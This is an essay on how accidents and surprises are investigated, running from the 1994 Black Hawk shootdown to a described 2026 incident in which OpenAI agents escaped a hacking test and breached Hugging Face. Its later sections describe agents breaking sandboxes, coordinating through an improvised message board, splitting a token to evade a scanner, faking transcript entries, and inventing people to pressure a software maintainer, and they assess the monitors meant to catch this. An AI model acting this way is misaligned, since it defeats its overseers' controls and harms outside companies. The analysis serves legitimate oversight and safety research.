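| Senior officer aboard the AWACS | The fighters were going to look at the contacts, which might be an Iraqi trap | Any idea how quickly the pilots would fire |
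| Black Hawk crews | They were using an identification code that Black Hawk pilots routinely used | The fighters' radio frequency, and the correct code for the zone |

The day's flight schedule gave no times for the Black Hawks, only the words "as required". The F-15 pilots picked up two slow contacts on radar, tried to identify them electronically and reported that they could not. They told the AWACS crew about the contacts twice, and nobody mentioned friendly helicopters. Each pilot then flew past once. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three, at speeds and distances that made the markings hard to see. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted on their sides, where Iraq's Hind helicopters carried weapons, and the lead pilot took them for Hinds. He asked the wingman to confirm, and the wingman did not say that he had been unable to identify them.

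Some invented numbers show how confident a pilot could have become before he even looked. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that unexpected helicopters are friendly, and that friendly ones fail to answer his signal only 2% of the time. If he gets no answer:

P(friendly | no answer) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90) ≈ 0.002

The chance that the helicopters are friendly is about 0.2%, but it rises to about 2% if friendly helicopters fail to answer one time in five. The pilots had little reason to suspect such a failure rate, because others who flew the same two jets just before and after them had no trouble with the equipment. But even a 0.2% chance of killing friends is a good reason for a second look if the helicopters are not threatening anyone.

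### The official finding and practical drift

The Air Force's accident board heard 137 witnesses and reported after six weeks. Its president blamed "a chain of events" that began with unclear guidance from the task force's commanders and continued with their failure to integrate army helicopters into air force operations. The AWACS crew's mistakes followed, and the chain ended with the lead pilot's misidentification and the wingman's silence. A later Air Force task force of more than 120 people named only two breakdowns in individual performance, one by the AWACS crew and one by the pilots.

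Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, had been a victim of friendly fire. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), he asked why each of these failures had seemed normal to the people involved. He blamed "practical drift", defined as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adapts the rules to its daily work, and usually nothing goes wrong. This becomes dangerous when two units meet and each assumes that the other is still following the rules.

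The crews' use of the wrong identification code fits this account. Black Hawk pilots were supposed to change codes when they entered the zone, but they told GAO that they routinely kept using the code for flights outside it and that nobody had corrected them. An investigator who writes only that the crews "used the wrong code" makes a common practice sound like a mistake made that morning.

The board's president also concluded that the wrong code had prevented the F-15s from getting an answer to one of their signals. A later Air Force analysis found that he was mistaken, and GAO agreed. With the settings the pilots described, their equipment should have shown an answer whatever the code, and nobody could explain why it had not. Investigators can be tempted to treat any broken rule they find near an accident as one of its causes.

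Drift explains the pilots' haste less well. A standing order required them to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft directly to the senior officer aboard the AWACS, and both pilots had read it. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's instruction to break off an intercept. The director of operations then told the F-15 unit's representative that the officer's word was final. The board did not know about this reminder, and its legal adviser told GAO that reporting directly "may not have been common practice". But the rule had not drifted out of use unnoticed, since a commander had just repeated it.

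Officials also told GAO about a rivalry between the F-15 pilots and the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous shootdown by a fighter. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and the task force's commander thought this was partly why the F-15 pilots hurried. He had received a letter of admonition over the accident, so he had some interest in blaming the pilots. But the squadron's own operations officer also thought they had acted too hastily. According to the mission director, the fighters had time to fly back to Turkey, refuel and return before the helicopters could have left the zone.

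### The method in five steps

An investigation based on local rationality would go roughly like this:

1. Rebuild the timeline separately for each participant, using only what that person could see, hear or remember at each moment.
2. Remove every "should have" from the draft.
3. Ask what else demanded each person's attention.
4. Sample ordinary days, to see whether the same practice usually ended well.
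5. Ask reviewers to judge the decision without telling them how it ended.

The AWACS record shows why the timelines need to be separate. The plane began receiving friendly signals from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes. For the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. On a combined timeline, these signals appear beside the pilots' reports of unknown contacts, as if one person had seen both. But one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it, so the investigator has to find out which of them was looking and when.

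In *A Tale of Two Postmortems*, a conference talk on how engineers review failures, Lund (2019) argues for the second step. Lund says that statements about what people could have done describe a reality "that never happened", and equates normative language with hindsight bias plus blame. The wingman told GAO that "we should have taken another pass", and added that he had been comfortable with the decision at the time. An investigator learns more from the second remark, because it prompts them to ask why two or three seconds had seemed enough.

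Lund's advice goes too far as a general ban, though. The requirement to report an intercept existed before the accident, so it isn't hindsight to point out that the pilots did not follow it. Investigators can replace each "should have" with the text of the rule, the evidence that the person knew it, and a count of how often others obeyed it. If there was no such rule, the "should have" probably depends on knowing the outcome.

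Asking what people were paying attention to helps explain both the quick look and the failure to stop the attack. The lead pilot stayed high as long as he could because he was worried about ground fire, flying into the ground and enemy aircraft. The senior officer aboard the AWACS was working out what to do if the helicopters were bait. That was a reasonable worry, since a colleague had called off an intercept a week earlier partly because he feared a trap.

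In the fourth step, an accident investigator compares the work that failed with earlier work that succeeded, much as an inquiry into a surprise attack checks the files from quiet periods. Surfing Complexity's *Telling the wrong story* gives an example from Optus, an Australian telephone company whose customers lost access to emergency services on 18 September 2025 during a firewall upgrade. According to the independent report, engineers had already completed 15 of 18 planned upgrades successfully. They therefore had good reason to consider the next one routine, but less reason to consider it safe. If each upgrade had a one-in-ten chance of causing an outage, 15 in a row would still succeed about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). An investigator would check whether the engineers did this upgrade the same way as the earlier ones. If they did, the fault lies in the method rather than in that night's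 crew.

The Air Force made some attempt at this in 1994 by interviewing people who had served on earlier AWACS crews. The board's president read the interviews and did not change his opinion.

Accident investigators did not always look at ordinary flights before judging, and neither did their critics. In 1993 the Air Force's civilian head, Sheila Widnall, wrote that peacekeeping flights needed no special training because "pre-mission briefings are sufficient". Eflein writes in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* that these words "proved fatally inaccurate". They may have been wrong, but one shootdown does not prove it. Comparing crews who had only the briefings with crews who had trained for the mission would provide better evidence.

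### Judging without the outcome

The fifth step has the best experimental support. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent, and divided the versions between the reviewers. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the harm was permanent. Changing temporary harm to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

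These reviewers were specialists judging their own kind of work, so the result applies more directly to real investigations than Baron and Hershey's experiment with undergraduates. It may also understate the problem, because the patient suffered some harm in both versions. But it shows only that knowing the outcome sways reviewers. Reviewers who don't know the outcome can still be wrong about the care and may disagree with one another.

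Every reviewer knows the outcome of Pearl Harbor, but investigators can disguise smaller decisions more easily. The 1994 board filmed an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk from various heights and distances. It could have mixed these films with films of Hinds, shown each to other fighter pilots for three seconds, and asked what they saw. The share of pilots who mistook a Black Hawk for a Hind would have been much better evidence about the lead pilot's competence than anyone's opinion after the crash. Similarly, an Israeli commission could give officers the logs of several nights in Gaza, with the dates removed, and ask on which nights they would have woken the garrison.

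### What hospitals do in practice

Hospitals review deaths and injuries far more often than governments review surprise attacks. For years, their main method was root cause analysis, in which reviewers trace an incident back to the factors that contributed to it. In *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, Haylor, Sparkes and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 articles about investigations of suicides among mental health patients. More than 80% of this literature described root cause analysis as the dominant approach. Critics said it oversimplified causes and concentrated on the patient's last contact with staff. Several studies also found it produced weak recommendations that were unlikely to change how anyone worked.

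England's National Health Service is replacing it with reviews of the whole system of care, which are also meant to provide lessons from everyday work that goes well. Haylor and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested the new approach rigorously.

Challinor, Berzins and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, interviewed 19 staff at two English mental health trusts between June 2023 and September 2024. All of them thought the new reviews were more thorough, and nobody preferred the old ones. But some feared "missing the bad apple", or overlooking someone who had done wrong. Others thought blame was moving from frontline staff to middle managers. One said that similar incidents were still happening. Because these are staff opinions, they are better evidence of how staff experience the reviews than of whether patients are safer.

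### The same questions in foreign policy

Scholars of foreign policy have proposed similar remedies for official inquiries. Jervis (2022), in *Why postmortems fail*, argues that political pressure and psychological bias usually lead to flawed methods, such as studying failures without comparing them with successes. He had raised the same objection to the Senate committee's charge of groupthink over Iraq.

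Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, separate how surprised officials were from whether they should have been. They measure surprise by how far an event contradicted what officials believed, how many features of the threat were unexpected, and how widely the surprise spread through the government. They also warn that memory distorts later accounts of surprise. Analysts may understate theirs because it implies professional failure, while politicians may exaggerate theirs to justify having done nothing.

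To decide whether a surprise was excusable, Ikani and colleagues ask whether the analysts' warnings were accurate, timely and convincing, and whether decision makers paid attention, were open to unwelcome claims, and accepted the analysis. An inquiry should expect less if the threat was hard to diagnose, if the agency had few relevant resources, or if another crisis was under way.

This is more systematic than most official inquiries, but hindsight can still bias it. Accepting a warning is a virtue only if the warning deserved belief, and the same problem arose with Dahl's receptive leaders. Ikani and colleagues caution that bad reasoning can produce accurate conclusions, but they don't weight the excuses, so two panels could use the same list and reach opposite verdicts.

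*Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes grading warnings by degree, based on the quality of the analysis, how well the warning travelled through the organisation, and how receptive the decision makers were. V's email about Jericho Wall shows why this is useful. The analysis was good and reached senior officers, but they did not believe it, so better channels for warnings would not have fixed the problem.

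Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, offer a narrower measure called relative foresight, which compares a leader's forecast with those of other people who had similar information. Their main example is President Obama's 2011 decision to raid the compound in Pakistan where American forces found and killed bin Laden. Obama put the chance that bin Laden was there at 50%, while the other estimates were 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%.

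Friedman and Zeckhauser score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Obama's score is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, which is 0.74 standard deviations worse than the average of 0.15 for all six estimates, although the raid is one of his best-known successes.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's measure is less objective than they claim. They suggest that a researcher could justifiably leave out the 40% estimate, which came from a team whose job was to be sceptical. Leaving it out nearly doubles Obama's gap, to about 1.4 standard deviations. The measure also rewards luck when applied to a single case. If bin Laden had been elsewhere, the same 50% estimate would have easily beaten the average. They accept that luck is a problem and want researchers to average many forecasts, but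 an inquiry into one attack seldom has many.

A measure of relative foresight also cannot reveal a mistake that everyone shares. Almost all the American analysts were wrong about Cuba in 1962, so few would score badly against their colleagues. This protects individuals from unfair blame, but an inquiry that used only this measure would miss the fault in the agency.

The comparison does help with the Yom Kippur War. Most of Anwar Sadat's military advisers doubted that attacking Israel could win concessions. His war minister was so sceptical that he refused to prepare plans, and Sadat dismissed him. The Israeli analysts who thought Egypt had poor prospects in a war therefore agreed with much of Egypt's own high command, but they wrongly assumed that Sadat would take its advice.

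### Whether anyone remains accountable

Critics of local rationality object that enough context can make any conduct look reasonable, so nobody is ever accountable. The 1994 case gives them some support. The Air Force investigated 14 officers and tried only one, the AWACS officer who supervised the controllers. The court acquitted him. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling.

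Explaining why each decision made sense can also move blame upwards without end. The task force's commander had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff because he saw a problem with how the F-15 crews were supervised. His superior replied that he could not spare one. That refusal also made sense, because the superior had so few such pilots, and whoever had set that number presumably had reasons too.

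But explaining why someone acted does not settle whether the act was acceptable. Judging that requires a standard from before the accident, such as a rule the person knew and could have followed, or what competent colleagues did in the same position. By that standard, the lead pilot has a fair defence for mistaking one helicopter for another in three or four seconds, and a weaker one for not reporting the intercept. The wingman's position is worse because he fired knowing that he had not identified the helicopters, even though the lead pilot had asked him, so he would have been at fault even if they had been Iraqi.

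The Air Force eventually applied something like this standard. In August 1995, 16 months after the shootdown and six days after a congressional hearing, its chief of staff found that seven officers had not met Air Force standards. He disqualified both pilots from flying duties for three years and barred three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least as long. The timing suggests that political pressure played a part, but he could impose these sanctions without claiming that the pilots should have known who was in the helicopters.

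Finding out why people acted and deciding whom to punish may also require separate investigations. On the day of the shootdown, the task force's commander ordered a safety investigation, in which the Air Force promises witnesses confidentiality because often only they know what happened. Later that day, the Secretary of Defense replaced the safety investigation with a public accident investigation. The public learned more as a result, but the pilots had to give their accounts to a board whose evidence could be used to discipline them. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported receiving one friendly electronic reply. Nine days later, he told the board that the reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment fault.

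## How the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was investigated

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An agent is a language model that works on a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

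Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had reached its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own systems. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

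### Two reports on one day

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. The same day, METR, which studies the risks of AI models, published a 91-page analysis with Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher did the work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

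| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked for it | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Time available | About five weeks | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Period covered | April to July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Records | System logs and millions of past runs, including training runs | About 1,300 agent transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Causes | Impossible exercises, very persistent models, and messages between agents | Impossible exercises, long runs, and a shared message board |
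| Main motive for the attack | Finding solutions to the exercises | Learning how the exercises were scored |
| Not examined | How staff handled the early signs, left to a separate review | Staff decisions, the models' training, and whether the behaviour was part of a pattern |

The transcripts record most of what the agents did, along with the reasoning they wrote while doing it. The Pearl Harbor inquiries had no comparable record. About 1,200 agents had used a message board that they improvised in a software store OpenAI let them share, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

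### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI describes the attack as a familiar kind of cheating, in which the agents looked for the solutions online instead of doing the exercises. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand the automatic scorer.

METR's explanation starts with exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face partly to look for clues about it.

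Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the exercises would find most of this effort senseless. METR could understand it because the agents had written down their mistaken belief. METR was applying the principle of local rationality, with far better evidence than accident investigators usually get. The F-15 pilot of 1994, by contrast, had to explain his actions afterwards to a board that could help to punish him.

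The two summaries make the disagreement about motive look larger than it is. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% as after the scorer and about 30% as after solutions or past attempts. METR had no time to check the labels carefully. The evidence favours METR's reading only moderately.

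The transcripts also corrected an earlier account. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's technical report, suggested in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may have been right about that, but METR found agents in the transcripts writing that the attack was outside their task and then continuing. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its servers, which is weak evidence of what they understood.

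### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's chronology makes it possible to separate some of what its staff had seen from what they learned later.

| Date | What staff had found | What they did | What they apparently did not know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated | Agents had been leaving notes for one another since 12 May |
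| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents using the software store as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents control the store | They take it offline and rebuild it, and tests resume on 7 July | The leaders of incident response are unaware of the message board and its significance |
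| 19 July | An alert points to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | They stop the tests | Agents had attacked Hugging Face the week before |

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June, though, nobody needed hindsight about Hugging Face to question the decision to continue, because the responders had already identified the message board and the route through the network.

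The on-call staff were not necessarily careless. They were supervising a hacking test, where signs of hacking are normal. The alert was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for ways in, and agents may have set off such alerts every week. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts there were or what the on-call staff had been told about the events of May. Without those two facts, an outsider can show that the information existed, but not that a competent person would have stopped the test.

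The leaders' ignorance is easier to criticise. One group of employees had found the message board on 27 June, but the people in charge of the response still did not know about it on 5 July. Telling them would have taken little effort and required no forecast. The Israeli army made a similar mistake when nobody briefed its new chief of staff on Hamas's plan.

OpenAI's decision to restart the tests raises a question about preparedness. By 5 July the responders knew that agents had taken over a service meant to give them software without internet access. They blocked the flaw the agents had used, removed a shared password and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed testing two days later, with at least tens of thousands of agents. An agent reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), about three hours after the earliest run in METR's data began.

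OpenAI attributes the new escape to a separate, previously unknown weakness. That excuses OpenAI for not fixing the weakness, but hardly for relying on the same service again so soon. OpenAI lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses, but describes no sustained effort to break the rebuilt service before the restart. An inspector could have asked for such an effort on 7 July without foreseeing an attack on anyone.

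Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated the report as evidence that the company had failed to act on several warnings. Judging that charge requires a wider comparison with other AI incidents. The two reports are a poor basis for settling it because METR had agreed not to examine staff decisions and OpenAI was reviewing its response process separately. The Turgeman panel in Israel left a similar gap by not investigating Hamas's attack plan.

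### Claims that new safeguards would have worked

OpenAI writes that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read the agents' reasoning and actions, would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded and revised this monitoring after studying the attack, so it should be expected to catch the same attack. Dorn's suggestion of torpedo nets at Pearl Harbor has the same weakness, because it was also made with knowledge of the attack.

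OpenAI did not publish how often its monitoring raises false alarms. Suppose OpenAI runs 30,000 harmless agents. Staff would have 300 false alarms to check if the monitoring wrongly flags 1% of the agents as serious, but only three if it wrongly flags one in 10,000. The number matters because, under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a flag is false. OpenAI could measure the rate by running the monitoring on old tests that ended without trouble.

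OpenAI also notes that the safety filters in its public products would have flagged the ExploitGym runs. But the task in ExploitGym is to exploit software, so the filters would presumably also have flagged agents that obeyed the rules. The filters might have prevented the attack by making the test impossible, but they would not have distinguished the dangerous runs from the ordinary ones.

A new experiment provides better evidence. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into systems outside its ExploitGym task, first with the basic instructions it gives research models and then with the instructions and software it uses in its products. In preliminary results, the second setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. No commission could run a similar test to see whether a higher alert under General Short would have changed what happened at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941.

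Investigators made much less use of this advantage than they could have. OpenAI had cut off access to the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore could not change one condition at a time, for example by removing the impossible exercises, to see whether the model still tried to escape. OpenAI did not say which model it used in its own experiment.

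### Runs in which nothing went wrong

OpenAI did compare the troubled runs with others, which most inquiries into surprise attacks fail to do. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22%. Yet 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Each unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as each of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

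This is strong evidence that impossible or very hard exercises contributed to the trouble, and it does not depend on picking out striking messages afterwards. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from difficulty alone, because agents with hard exercises probably kept working for longer, and OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

The training records are less conclusive. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common but became more serious. OpenAI says some other models also learned to use improvised channels. It would help to know how often models that never attacked anyone used them.

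OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. The attack on Hugging Face may have been rare, but that description is hard to reconcile with the repeated behaviour that led to it. By OpenAI's own chronology, agents built message boards and reached the internet in May, took over the software store in June, and did much of this again in July.

METR's sample was narrower. Its first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so the transcripts were selected almost entirely by outcome. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had contacted the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone, which let METR count how many joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

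But all these agents had found the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were probably no more than about 6% of the total. METR could not say why the others had stayed away, or whether they had never come across it. A random sample of a few hundred of the other agents' transcripts would have been useful.

### How far to trust the outside review

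OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and agreed to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It could remove any information that was not already public, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

METR disclosed these conditions and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admitted that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

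A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had editorial control and could refuse access next time. The reader praised the authors but wanted them to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. This is a reasonable objection to what the report left out, but a weaker one to its findings, some of which embarrassed OpenAI. For example, METR searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to the misconduct and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

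The short deadline was a more obvious source of error. OpenAI first offered METR two days and then invited it back twice. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others, but until the third visit METR's team thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. The team also spoke in depth to only nine OpenAI researchers, whereas the Roberts Commission heard 127 witnesses.

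Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so nobody could have read them all in six days. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Checking a sample of the work with another company's model would have reduced this risk.

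The records were also incomplete, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts. METR found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, all of them small, obvious tests. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter it, so METR could not rule out tampering there either.

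The two reports differ on some simple facts. METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, but OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 22% of the exercises. This second difference may exist because OpenAI's scorer accepted answers that agents found by other routes. Nobody reconciled the figures before publication, because METR's team had no mandate to check OpenAI's claims and, as Redwood Research also notes, had not seen OpenAI's report.

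### The Senate's questions

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to open an investigation. He asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with records of the company's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*).

Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's own chronology supports part of the charge, since on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June. After 5 July the company took the compromised service offline and made repairs before restarting, so it was not indifferent, though its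 response may have been inadequate. Calling the decision "reckless", as Hawley did, requires evidence of what the people who made it knew about the risk.

Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. An OpenAI spokesman replied to both senators that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). That reply does not answer Hawley's main charge, because the published report contains only a sentence or two about the decision of 27 June.

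METR had no power to demand the missing records, whereas the 9/11 Commission could obtain government files. In late July, just before its own investigation began, METR proposed that AI companies routinely log cases of agent misconduct and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Such a log would help show how unusual a new incident was. To judge the decision of 27 June, the Senate would need more specific records, covering every alert from OpenAI's hacking tests that spring, what the staff on duty knew about each one, and how often they stopped the test.

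## Testing the claim that warning signs about AI were ignored

OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff linked its agents to the breach of Hugging Face. The post describes how the company had earlier paused internal use of a model that kept getting around its restrictions, then restored limited access. A critic could easily cite the pause as a warning that OpenAI ignored. To test that claim, an investigator needs to know what the pause gave reason to expect, who knew about it, what OpenAI would have had to give up to act on it, and how many similar incidents led to no serious harm.

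### What the pause warned of

OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff gave it a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead of looking for a way out of the sandbox.

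In the other incident, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to a test. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a login token in the model's code. The model then split the token in two and rejoined the pieces only when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the code being scanned. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

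The agents in July also broke out of a sandbox, and many were looking for solutions, as in the earlier incidents. But neither earlier incident involved hundreds of agents working together or pointed to an attack on another company. The pause was therefore a fair warning that agents might behave this way, but it gave little reason to expect this particular attack. OpenAI's post does not mention the breach, so it does not show whether the paused model took part.

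OpenAI's logs contained a closer match. On 13 May an agent in a training run used a leaked Hugging Face token to look for a missing file. On 26 May other agents found six more tokens and used them to write to the site, as OpenAI reported in August. Hugging Face, the later target, appears in these entries, much as Pearl Harbor did in the "bomb plot" message of 1941. But OpenAI already knew the target when it investigated and described the entries. Staff had noticed some forbidden internet access around 26 May, but OpenAI does not say whether they noticed which sites the agents had accessed. OpenAI also has no evidence connecting this activity to the July breach. To judge the entries as a warning, someone would have to count the other sites that agents visited with leaked credentials that spring.

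### Whether OpenAI ignored it

OpenAI did not ignore the incidents that led to the pause. It cut off access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. The post doesn't date the pause, but access had resumed "several weeks" before 20 July, so the pause almost certainly came before the breach.

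The better criticism is that OpenAI applied the lesson too narrowly. In August it wrote that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on employees' coding use rather than on research, which included the hacking tests. The company was watching its staff's coding assistants more closely than agents it had asked to hack with some safeguards switched off. Anyone who knew about the monitoring and the tests could have questioned this in June without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

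It is unclear whether anyone knew about both. The people who used the paused model knew what it had done, but OpenAI has not said whether the on-call staff who let a hacking test continue on 27 June had heard about the model's behavior. If they had, the signs of agents moving through the network should have worried them more, and if they had not, the fault lies mainly with whoever should have told them.

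Extending the monitor to the hacking tests would have had some drawbacks. OpenAI admits that the first version was deliberately conservative, and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less. Stopping the tests altogether would have been a worse precaution, because they show how dangerous a model is before the company releases it. Delaying the tests until the monitor covered them would have had a much smaller downside. After the breach, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, but that response is a poor guide to what it should have done in June.

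The claim also tends to get stronger as people repeat it. OpenAI conceded only that it could have responded earlier, but The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, since agents got back onto the internet within days of the repairs in early July.

### How to get a base rate

OpenAI's post does not give the number of incidents before the pause or the number of runs in which nothing happened. It describes some minor incidents that the new safeguards missed when staff replayed old tasks. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. Another such incident would be a weak warning if similar ones happened every week without causing harm.

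METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and the incident also involved deception. METR collected the cases wherever it could find them, so the total can't be used to calculate a rate.

To work out how often a warning sign is followed by a given outcome, a company has to define the sign, the outcome and the period, and choose what to count, before it starts counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 models broke out of their sandboxes 200 times in a year, and that one of those breakouts led to an attack on an outside company. The attack rate is then 0.5% per breakout but 5% per model that broke out. A manager deciding whether to pause a model needs the rate per model. At 5%, a pause that would prevent the attack is justified if the attack would do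 more than 20 times as much harm as the pause.

The 5% is very rough, though, because one case in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The company could get a firmer figure by counting a more common outcome, such as any unauthorised login to an outside system. To tell whether a breakout made an attack more likely, it would also need the rate for models that had never broken out.

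Even a large collection of transcripts needs to be properly sampled. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a study that found 698 credible cases of AI scheming in more than 180,000 public transcripts, or about 0.4%. People are more likely to share a conversation when something strange happens in it, so the rate among all conversations is probably much lower. The increase over time is more informative, because credible cases rose 4.9-fold during the study while online discussion of scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

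### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, accidentally measured the fraction of runs in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In late July 2026, it was comparing two simulated networks by asking agents to hack into them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 such actions, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

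Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the models differed greatly.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall figure therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

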